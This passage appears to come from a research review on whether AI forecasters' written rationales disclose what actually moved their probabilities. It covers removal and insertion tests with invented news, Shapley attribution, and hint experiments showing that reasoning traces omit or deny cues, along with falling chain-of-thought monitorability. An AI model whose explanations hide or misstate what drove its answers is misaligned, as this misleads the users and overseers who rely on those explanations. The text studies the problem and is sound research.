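The stated probability in this experiment is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and removing an article can change the answer. Suppose the model reads an article naming the stadium and answers "Jan Breydel Stadium" with a probability of 0.7. Without the article, it answers "Ibrox", also with 0.7. The measured shift is zero, although the probability of Jan Breydel Stadium has fallen from 0.7 to at most 0.3. If the model had instead given Ibrox 0.4, the measured shift would be 0.3, but that would be the difference between its confidence in two different events.

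This probably happens often. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time on questions where the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with about 26 to 33% on the rest, so removing the only article that names the correct answer should change the model's answer on many questions. Its answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. On average, a question's most common answer appeared in 66% of runs at the lowest level of randomness tested and 30% at the highest, and the removal experiment used a level in between. An average over three runs may therefore mix confidence in two or three different answers.

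A removal that changes the answer but not the confidence will usually change the text a lot, which weakens the correlation. Such removals are less likely to explain the 107 pairs, since a new answer usually comes with different wording. But if the original runs already gave different answers, their texts would differ so much that another change might not stand out. Asking for the probability of the original answer under both prompts would solve the problem, as would using yes-or-no questions.

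Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, do measure effects on a fixed answer. They treat each news article as an event and estimate how much more likely the correct answer is if the event happened than if it didn't. On 612 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, articles that favoured the correct answer raised its estimated probability by 0.20 on average, and articles that counted against it lowered it by 0.25. These effects are well above 0.05, so a single article can plausibly matter a lot. However, Tao and colleagues didn't examine rationales, and they used the measure to select questions that the news could help answer. Supposing that an event didn't happen is also a bigger change than not having read about it.

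A gap in the evidence can itself change a forecast. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, warn that a model may overestimate a person's risk of disease simply because the prompt lists some facts as unknown. For tables of patient data, they fill the gaps with typical values. There is no typical news article to fill a gap with, which is another reason to replace a removed article with an irrelevant one.

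### When two articles report the same fact

Removing one text at a time can miss an influence entirely, as in the earlier example of two articles with the same hearing date. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a model is asked for the release date of a television series. One text in its prompt reports the date, and another is a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either text alone leaves the answer almost as likely as before, so both appear unimportant.

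The table illustrates this with two articles, A and B, and made-up forecasts. In the middle column, both articles report the same fact. In the right-hand column, each article contains half of an argument that works only when the model has both halves.

| | Same fact in A and B | Half the argument in each |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with neither article | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast with A only | 80% | 60% |
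| Forecast with B only | 80% | 60% |
| Forecast with both | 80% | 80% |
| Shift from removing A alone | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shift from removing both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, deals with this by adding the articles in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. When A and B report the same fact, A moves the forecast by 0.20 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.10. The same goes for B, and the two values add up to the full shift of 0.20. In general, if N is a set of n articles and p(S) is the forecast from a subset S, the value of article i is

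φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [p(S with i) − p(S)]

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of articles in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the articles in S come before i.

The Shapley values are the same in both columns of the table, but removing a single article shifts the forecast by 0 in one column and by 0.20 in the other. Shapley values therefore don't show whether the forecast would change if one article were removed, so it helps to have both measures when judging a rationale.

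Single removals can also miss a contribution when the contributors don't overlap, because they can lose credit that depends on how several contributors work together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on dividing credit among cooperating models, describes a case without overlap in which a method based on Shapley values gave three models 3, 11 and 0 points, while single removals gave them 0, 8 and 0.

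Duplication is especially likely in news forecasting, since many outlets carry the same story. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, also from 2026, notes that documents found for a single query tend to overlap. In the Sarfati experiment, overlap would hide real influences among the 843 pairs with small shifts. It could also inflate the 23%. Removing a duplicated article should change neither the forecast nor the argument, so if noise moves the probability by more than 0.05, the pair looks like an undisclosed influence.

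Sarfati and colleagues also ran each question with no articles, which makes it possible to check for overlap. If removing all the articles moves the probability far more than the single removals do in total, the articles probably duplicate one another. They don't report this comparison in their results section. With up to five articles per question, they could also have computed exact Shapley values using at most 32 prompts per question, compared with six for the original and the single removals. The number of prompts doubles with each extra article, so 30 articles would require more than a billion, and researchers would have to sample some of the orders in which articles can be added. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over many combinations can dilute the score of a text that matters only alongside another, and they got better results by averaging only the largest effects, such as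 the top 20%.

A simpler option is to remove evidence in rounds. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests fact-checking models this way, by removing the evidence they cite. If the verdict stays the same after the first round, the model may have cited the wrong evidence or relied little on what it cited. If the verdict still hasn't changed once all the evidence is gone, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training. With a forecaster, one could remove the articles it cites, ask again, and then remove whatever it cites next. If the probability holds steady while the rationale moves from one report of a fact to another, duplicate reports explain why the first removal had no effect.

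Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *LEAP* that readers can't tell from a written rationale how much one piece of evidence influenced the forecast. Their system keeps only one item of evidence from each group that shares a source before it computes a forecast.

### Testing the claims in the rationale

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, wanted to find out how far forecasts on past events depend on information from after the forecast date. They split each rationale into separate factual claims, showed the model different subsets of the claims, and used Shapley values to measure how much each claim contributed to the model's prediction. A rationale often has 10 to 20 claims or more, so they estimated the values from a sample of subsets. They tested Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 Yes or No questions.

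On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, leaked claims accounted for at most 0.6% of total influence when the models had no search tool. With a search tool that was supposed to block later news, the share rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. Weighting claims by influence is useful because a leaked claim that has no effect on the forecast does less damage than one that determines it.

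The method has two limits as a test of faithfulness. It shows which claims move the model's forecast when the model reads them back, and these may differ from the claims that produced the original forecast. A persuasive point that the model added after settling on a number could receive a large share. The method also starts from the claims in the rationale, so it gives no share to an article that moved the forecast but that the rationale does not mention.

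## Inserting evidence: does the rationale disclose what changed the forecast

When researchers insert an invented news article into a forecaster's prompt, the rationale nearly always mentions it. Disclosure looks much better here than in removal tests, where the reasoning trace often didn't measurably change even though the probability did. But a mention doesn't show that the article affected the forecast, because forecasters also cite inserted articles that don't change their probabilities. They also point out that two articles conflict, then forecast as confidently as they would with only one. A rationale can therefore mention the right evidence while the forecaster gives it the wrong weight.

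### One misleading article per question

For the insertion experiment in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The researchers added each article to the prompt, ran the forecaster three times and had Claude Sonnet judge whether each reasoning trace cited the article. The forecaster adopted the misleading evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, adopted it without citing it on 2.5%, and mentioned but resisted it on 14.7%. The numbers of questions in the table are calculated from these percentages.

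| | Trace cites the article | Trace doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster adopts the evidence | 397 | 12 |
| Forecaster resists the evidence | 72 | 8 |

The forecaster adopted the evidence on 409 questions and did not disclose its influence on 12 of them (2.9%). A question counts as disclosed if any of its three traces cites the article, which is generous because a user usually sees only one trace. Counting the traces separately raises the undisclosed rate only to 3.8% (46 of 1,227).

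The rate here is likely to be lower than the 23% in the removal test, because an inserted article is easier to disclose than an ordinary one. Claude wrote each inserted article to mislead the forecaster on that question, so it probably makes the most striking claim in the prompt. The removal test used whatever genuine articles came with the question, including background pieces and repeats of the same story. One of these might move the forecast by a few points through a passing detail, which the trace could easily leave out. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality, and a model that relies heavily on one article should be more likely to mention it.

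The two tests also measured disclosure differently. In the insertion test, a judge checked whether the trace cited the inserted article, while the removal test compared the wording of whole traces. A trace that cited every article in the prompt would therefore pass the insertion test, even if it didn't indicate which ones affected the forecast.

Finally, the rates have different denominators. The 2.9% is a share of the questions on which the forecaster adopted the article, while the 23% is a share of the removals that moved the probability by more than 0.05. Sampling noise alone probably explains some of those shifts. The paper warns against comparing the two rates directly.

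The table also shows that a citation is weak evidence that the article influenced the forecast. The traces cited the article on 97% of the questions where the forecaster adopted it and on 90% of those where it didn't. The article moved the forecast on 83.6% of all the questions, and on 84.6% of those where the trace cited it. The correlation between mention and influence, which Siegel and colleagues recommend as a measure of faithfulness, is only about 0.13. These figures are rough because the bottom row has just 80 questions. The judge also rated whether each trace accepted, weighed or rejected the article, which might better distinguish the forecasts it moved from those it didn't, but the headline figures use only the citations.

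### Forecasts that rest on an invented event

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar test on larger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model read a question and five news passages, with an invented article placed first. On questions about stocks, the article reported an event but gave no price or forecast, so the model had to work out the direction. When a model's original forecast was opposite to the direction the article implied, adding the article reversed it 82% of the time. Rerunning the original prompt without the article reversed it 17% of the time.

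As a control, the researchers replaced the invented article with a genuine one that the system hadn't already found. They counted how often each article changed the system's decision, which for stocks was up, down or a move too small to act on. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions and the invented one changed 64%. On questions from prediction markets, where a decision changed if the probability crossed 50%, the figures were 17% and 52%.

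Zhang and Stadie conclude that the presence of a new document accounts for about a third of the effect and the invented claim for the rest. The document's share may be smaller, because rerunning an unchanged forecaster with a different random seed changed 18% of decisions on a similar set of stock questions. But the researchers had the invented article written to push the forecast on one question in a chosen direction, while the genuine article was simply recent news. A true report of an equally relevant event might, and should, move the forecast just as far. The control is good evidence that the models respond to an article's content and not merely to having more text to read, but it doesn't show that they find false news more persuasive than true news.

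A language model judge then checked whether each rationale gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast. The share that did was 95% for forecasts made from a single search, 77% for individual agents in a rebuilt version of the system by Alur and colleagues, and 80% for individual runs in a rebuilt version of a system from the AI company xAI. These agents and runs read more articles, so the invented one made up less of their evidence.

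The stock prompt has the model give the number first and then a rationale of two or three sentences, so the rationale can't have helped produce the number. The model still usually names the event that changed the forecast, which is impressive in so few sentences.

A reader can't tell from the rationale alone whether the invented event reversed the forecast or only supplied a new reason for the same decision. The decision changed in only 60% of the single-search forecasts, and in at least 35% of them the rationale relied on the event but the decision was the same as without it. In many of these cases the original forecast probably already favoured the article's direction, and the article may have pushed the probability further that way.

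A rationale can list an event first without showing how much it moved the forecast, as an example about Disney shows. Without the invented article, the rebuilt xAI system forecast a five-day return of +1.4%, and one of its eight runs cited growing streaming profits and a record opening for *Toy Story 5*. With the invented article, which reported a surprise $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, the forecast fell to −2.4%. One run's rationale listed the fine first, then threats to the broadcaster ABC's licences, a European patent ruling and extreme heat in Florida, and concluded that these risks outweighed the film. The positive forecast without the article suggests that the other three risks would not have made the forecast negative on their own, though a reader of the rationale might assume they would. This comparison is imperfect because the system does its own searching and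 its runs may have read different articles.

### Doubts that don't reach the forecast

Only 4 to 6% of the rationales included any doubt about whether the invented event was real, although the stock prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically. To test whether the models could detect the fabrications, Zhang and Stadie showed them each passage separately and asked if it was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, so their answers would be a poor basis for discarding news. They did have some ability to distinguish the two, since they picked out the invented passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of the five was fabricated.

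A rationale that expresses no doubt about the fine may still be faithful. If the model took the fine at face value when it made the forecast, a rationale that does the same is accurate. Adding a sentence of doubt would make the rationale look more careful without improving the forecast.

Something similar happened in the rebuilt version of the system by Alur and colleagues, where a supervisor reads the agents' forecasts. In 29% of the runs with an invented article, the supervisor wrote in its rationale that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But its confidence was high enough to override the agents in only 10 of 300 runs. Thin sourcing is usually a reason to be less confident, so requiring high confidence makes it harder for this kind of doubt to change the forecast. In another 180 runs, the supervisor overrode the agents 15 times, and 11 of those changes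 moved the forecast towards the outcome the invented article supported.

This is the opposite problem to undisclosed influence. The system almost never lowers its forecast to allow for the sensible warning in the text, though a user who reads the warning might assume that it has.

### Two articles that point in opposite directions

A forecaster that reads one report favouring a rise and another favouring a fall should mention the conflict in its rationale and make a more cautious forecast. Zhang and Stadie tested this by adding two invented, opposing articles to 41 stock questions. The rationales mentioned a conflict 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the model read only one invented article. None of the 614 rationales expressed uncertainty about the direction.

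The forecasts were no more cautious either. With no invented articles, 68% were too small to act on, compared with 30% with one invented article and 31% with two. The typical forecast with two was 1.9 times as large as the original. Forecasts were decisive as often when the rationale mentioned the conflict as when it didn't.

Part of this may come from the prompt, which requires a numeric answer and a direction. "Flat" is an allowed direction, but a rationale of two or three sentences leaves little space for discussing uncertainty. A single return also expresses uncertainty poorly, because a forecaster that thinks a 5% rise and a 5% fall are equally likely should answer 0%, as should one that expects no change. Repeating the test with yes-or-no questions would be useful, since a forecaster can show uncertainty on those by moving its probability towards 50%.

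The two articles also need not strictly contradict each other. For Texas Instruments, one article reported an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple, and the other reported a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. Both could be true, and a forecaster could reasonably decide that the deal matters more. But the model's forecast, originally +0.6%, depended on which article came first. With the deal first, the forecast was +4.0%, and the rationale described the lawsuit as small relative to the company's market value. With the lawsuit first, the forecast was −6.5%, and the rationale described the lawsuit as the dominant evidence of the day.

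Both rationales are plausible, and each names the article its forecast followed. Neither printed passage mentions the order of the articles, which was the only thing the researchers changed. These are single runs, so sampling noise may account for some of the gap. Across all the questions, order had a much smaller effect. The forecast followed the main article 44% of the time when that article came first and 35% when it came second, so the content usually mattered more. Still, a judge who checks only whether the rationale cites the decisive article would pass both Texas Instruments rationales, and a reader of either one would not know how easily the forecast could have gone the other way.

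### The publisher and the wording

Lu and Zhang tested whether an article's stated source affects how much it shifts a model's forecast, using small open models and questions from ForecastBench. They added five invented articles per question and labelled the same articles as coming from major wire services, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in their news collection. The label made almost no difference, with average shifts in probability of 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. Five balanced articles on the same topics shifted the forecasts by only 0.036.

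They write that the forecaster's reasoning never takes the publisher into account, but they don't report how many rationales name one. If a rationale attributed a claim to Reuters, it would be citing a name that didn't influence the forecast. This would mislead readers, who would naturally take "Reuters reports" as part of the reason for a high probability.

The forecaster may not have seen the publisher label. Another step in the system first condenses each article into bullet points, and its prompt asks for specific facts but not for the publisher. If the summary omits the name, the forecaster can't use it. People who rely on the system would still get forecasts that don't account for the publisher, but this wouldn't show that language models can't judge sources. The remedy would be to pass the name to the forecaster and test again.

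One forecaster had instructions to weigh base rates heavily and treat single-source reports sceptically. Five invented articles moved its forecasts by 0.290, compared with 0.215 for the same model with a plain prompt. The sceptical version also kept fewer articles, so the invented ones made up a larger share of what it read, which may explain some of the difference. But the instructions clearly didn't protect it. They allow a large move away from the base rate when reports describe concrete, confirmed developments, and an invented article can describe such developments as easily as a true one.

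On the question of whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, the forecast rose from 15% to 95% after the model read five invented articles, one of which reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. In its reasoning for this and two similar forecasts, the model cited the articles as recent confirmed developments and explicitly set the base rate aside. A forecast near 95% would make sense if Tether had filed for bankruptcy. The rationale is fairly good in one respect, because it discloses the false claim that most of the argument depends on, and a reader can find out in a minute that the claim is false.

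The publisher's label had no effect, but wording inside the text can change how far a model moves its probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models an everyday situation and asked how likely a statement about it was, with and without one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the average move was in the right direction for all 15 model set-ups and ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points. With the second, the average move was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15.

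If the models were discounting hearsay, smaller moves would be reasonable, but doubt about a speaker shouldn't normally reverse an update. The share of moves in the wrong direction also rose in the three set-ups that Jhang examined first, from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the much smaller OLMo-2. These items come from photo captions rather than the news, and nobody has established how large the right update would be, so we can't tell from this study whether either wording led to the correct weight.

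The measured influence of the same evidence can also depend on how the researcher asks for the probability. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, extreme answers became less common in every set-up, but in most, the forecasts also moved less in response to the new sentence. OLMo-2's average move fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, and gpt-6.1-sol's fell from 25.3 to 22.8. This is another reason to use the same format when comparing rationales from different systems.

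### Updating on genuine news

When researchers invent an article, they know which way the forecast should move if the model believes it. The right direction is less clear with real news, so Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, used human forecasters as a reference. For each of 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, they asked models for a probability before and after the news item and checked whether it moved the same way (up, down or unchanged) as the Metaculus community's forecast. The models agreed with the community 22 to 35% of the time, while random guessing would agree about 33% of the time.

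These were small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, and the test was harsh. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and any difference between the two answers counted as an update, so a model that randomly answered 6 and then 7 would appear to have reacted to the news. The community forecast may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the chosen article.

When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, agreement rose from 34% to 49% for the best model. Part of the gain may come from the larger models answering "leave it alone" more often. But it also fits the other experiments, in which models could describe how a piece of evidence bears on the question better than they could adjust a number to match. The two larger models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead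 of just the latest item.

Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as often too conservative, but Jhang points out that they mainly report errors and agreement on direction, and don't directly compare the size of the models' updates with the humans'. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the opposite problem. It gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses and compared the size of each update with what the outcomes justified. Qwen3, without extra training for the task, made updates about eight times too large. Even the model with the best Brier score made updates more than twice the justified size, so good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model gives each piece of evidence the right weight.

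The framing of genuine news can also move a forecast, and framing is harder to cite than a fact. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 65 prediction markets on whether Russia or Ukraine would control particular places. Without news, three models put the chance of capture about 2.0 percentage points above the market price on average. With English-language news and related material, the gap grew to 3.4 points. When the added material moved a forecast towards capture, the change was wrong 64 to 72% of the time. But only three of these markets resolved Yes, so upward changes would probably have often been wrong whatever caused them.

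The reasoning traces used two to four times as many offensive verbs for Russia as for Ukraine. They contained 60 discussions of what would follow "if Russia succeeds" and none of what would follow if Ukraine did. A careful reader could notice this slant across many traces, but a single trace that cites its articles accurately would look fine. The counts don't prove that the slant moved the probabilities, since the facts in the articles could explain both, but a check for citations would miss the slant either way.

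Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can say in advance what their forecasts will depend on. They had models predict which factual questions their forecasts would disagree about, then compared many finished forecasts of the same event to find the actual disagreements. On 59 college basketball games, the same model made the predictions and wrote the forecasts, and it could read all the scouting reports behind them. Even so, the overlap between predicted and actual disagreements was lower than when the researchers shuffled the two lists at random. Some of the mismatch may come from different levels of detail. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while its forecasts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

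A factor can also carry great weight without causing any disagreement. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy starts from the same view of its cash reserves, the reserves won't appear on the list of disagreements, even though they may be the main reason for the probability. So the study doesn't show that the models misjudge what matters most. A user who reads a single rationale can check the facts it names but will miss many of the assumptions that might change in another run. In the basketball forecasts, it took five of the nine runs on each game to find 61% of the distinct points on which the nine disagreed.

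## Influences that rationales leave out

A forecaster's rationale will usually discuss the news articles the model was given. It is less likely to mention a market price in the prompt, an outcome memorized in training or the wording of the question. Researchers have measured how memorized outcomes affect forecasts and have also checked the rationales, nearly all of which showed no sign of memorization. For prices and wording, the main studies of forecasters score only the probabilities, so the evidence that rationales omit these influences comes from experiments outside forecasting.

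### Hidden cues

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the standard experiment, which adds a cue favouring one answer to the prompt, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cue changed the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) extended the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it.

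In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint in turn. Hints changed the answer in about 29% of the runs that contained one, and Young used these runs to compare ways of judging whether a model disclosed the hint. By the stricter standard, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

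Models were least likely to disclose hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Forecasters can encounter similar influences, since a system that updates its forecasts daily may see its forecast from the day before, and a market price summarises other people's opinions. But forecasters might not leave these influences out as often, because the experiments used exam questions with known answers and the hints were often ones that a model shouldn't follow.

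A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers that followed them. The answers are probably shorter, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap still matters because people who use commercial forecasters usually see a summary and not the trace. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If forecasters behave the same way, they would rarely acknowledge the influence of a market price, since it is usually helpful.

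Denying an influence is worse than leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question and then used them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, an expert's suggestion might lead a model to look harder at one option and find a good argument for it, and that argument could then settle the answer. This seems right, but a reader of a forecast would still want to know about the suggestion, because without it the model might have looked harder at something else.

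In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting any cue. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two names, so that the correct answer is Yes for exactly one question in each pair. One question was whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the printed example its reasoning was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern. With the names reversed, the correct answer was Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs. This time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

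Each argument looks acceptable by itself, and neither mentions the order of the names. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards Yes or No on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the criteria exclude small biases, such as a lean of five percentage points, that would matter in a probability forecast.

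The new wording may also have led the models to recall different facts, and their reasoning could accurately describe what they recalled. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the models sometimes changed a fact between the two questions, such as a film's release date, in a way that supported the same answer to both.

### Explanations that help and still omit things

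*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, provides the best evidence in favour of models' explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. Five observer models predicted each model's answer to the second case. Seeing the model's explanation of the first case raised their average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting.

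The explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the observers' errors, a share called the normalised gain. The result also held when the observers read the reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

Models' own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the other models'. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still provided 88 to 95% as much gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from naming factors that any competent model would identify as relevant.

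Explanations can produce a large gain even if they all leave out the same influence. Suppose a model gives the same answer to both cases in 70 of 100 pairs, changes its answer because of age in 20 and changes it because of sex in 10. Without an explanation, an observer who assumes that the answer stays the same is right 70 times. If every explanation describes the effect of age but none mentions sex, the observer can be right 90 times, a gain of 67%. The test also can't detect an influence that is the same in both cases, so a hint that appeared in every prompt could shift every answer without lowering the gain.

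Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation left out sex, the only thing that had changed. The average gain on these dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes. Forecasting is probably closer to the diagnosis task, since its questions have factual answers and models have less reason to avoid naming what matters, but no model in this study forecast from news articles.

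Mayne and colleagues also object that hint experiments will stop being informative as newer models learn to ignore the hints. This is a good objection to using the experiments as a general measure, but it applies less to forecasters. Ignoring a market price would usually make a forecaster less accurate, so market prices should continue to influence forecasts however capable the models become.

Models' visible reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write. It concluded that models will probably become harder to monitor as a result. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already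 see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra.

### A market price in the prompt

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as the probability of that event. Some forecasters receive this price along with the news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that can run with or without the price, and calls the price the most powerful single input for questions that have a market.

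Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, measured how GPT-5.1's forecasts change when it is given the market price. They used 856 markets on whether a company would say a particular word, such as a product name, on its next earnings call. The model forecast each market a week ahead from different sets of evidence.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.264 |
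| News | 0.237 |
| Previous call's transcript | 0.204 |
| Transcript and news | 0.199 |
| Transcript, news and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, with an instruction to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone, without the model | 0.140 |

Adding the market price closed more than half of the gap between the model and the market, and telling the model to start from that price closed most of the rest. With that instruction, the model's forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50% in only 70 of the 856 markets, and the price scored better in 42 of those. Much of the final forecast's accuracy therefore came from the price, and the model would have done slightly better by copying it.

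Kim and colleagues scored only the probabilities and did not examine the rationales. The hint experiments suggest that many rationales would leave the price out, especially in a short summary. This inference could be wrong, because using a market price is acceptable, unlike using a leaked exam answer, and a model told to start from the price has an obvious reason to mention it. Rationales seem more likely to omit the price when it appears in the prompt without comment or when the model comes across it in a search. Researchers could test this by keeping the articles the same, changing the price from 40% to 60%, and checking how far the forecast moves and whether the rationale mentions the price.

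A rationale that omits a market price would mislead readers by making the forecast look independent of the market. Suppose a market is at 70% and a forecaster gives 72%, with a rationale that discusses only the transcript and the news. A reader would think two independent sources agree and become more confident, although the forecast may be mostly a copy of the market price.

A reader who knows that the forecaster saw the price still doesn't know how much the price mattered. In *ForecastBench* (2024), GPT-4o saw the crowd's estimate for each market question and had a Brier score of 0.069 when prompted to reason in a scratchpad, but a worse score of 0.146 when prompted to answer directly. It can't have been copying the estimate in both cases, or the scores would have been the same. GPT-4 did slightly better when it answered directly (0.087 against 0.100), so reasoning first doesn't always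 help a model use the estimate better.

The market price's influence is easier to track if the system adds the price after the model has made its forecast. Alur and colleagues keep market prices out of their forecaster's prompt and separately test ways of combining the price with the forecast. On heavily traded markets, the best combination gave the forecaster about a third of the weight and did better than either alone. Kim and colleagues use a hybrid, in which the model sees the price and the system then adds 70% of the market's probability to 30% of the model's. If the market is at 45% and the model says 80%, the result is 55.5%. The model's rationale would support 80%, and anyone who knows the formula could work out the effect of the last step, but not how much the price had already influenced the 80%.

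### An outcome the model remembers

Researchers often test forecasters on past events because they can score the answers immediately. The model may have read about the outcome in training, so researchers tell it to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works. They told nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using no information from after January 1, 2023. The set included 201 questions that resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 that resolved after the latest.

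Without the instruction, the models' Brier scores were about 0.13 better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. The older questions weren't much easier, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on them in the first two weeks and 0.243 on the newer ones.

The reasoning showed almost no sign of this. GPT-4o checked the traces on the older questions for anything a person could only have known after the cutoff, and found nothing in 98.8% of those from reasoning models and 98.2% of those from other models. It agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36, so the check seems reliable for explicit references to later information. The remaining gap was larger for the reasoning models (0.097 compared with 0.067), even though slightly more of their traces passed the check.

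Some of the advantage may come from knowledge of the period rather than of the outcome. A model trained on 2024 news has information about which conflicts were getting worse, even if its training data didn't include how a particular question resolved. The same ambiguity affects a comparison on questions from the last quarter of 2024, in which DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. But the prompt ruled out both kinds of knowledge and neither appeared in the traces, so either would be an undisclosed influence. This evidence applies to the forecasts as a group and can't identify which ones relied on memory.

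In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. The printed part of its reasoning describes such ceasefires as fairly rare and gives a rough starting point of 10 to 20%. The model may have gone lower because it recalled that there was no ceasefire, or because of something else in its reasoning. A reader can't tell which, since 4% was also a sensible forecast for someone who didn't know the outcome.

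Asking for reasoning can change how much a model relies on memory. Without the date instruction, step-by-step reasoning made forecasts worse on the older questions and better on the newer ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had been recalling outcomes directly and that writing out an argument interrupted this. If so, the same model may base its forecast on different things for the same question, depending on whether it writes a rationale.

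Zhang and colleagues, who weigh each claim in a rationale by its Shapley value, also use their method to look for remembered facts. They calculate how much of the total influence comes from claims that nobody could have known on the forecast date:

leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if it isn't. If three claims have values of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 and only the second is leaked, the leaked share is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

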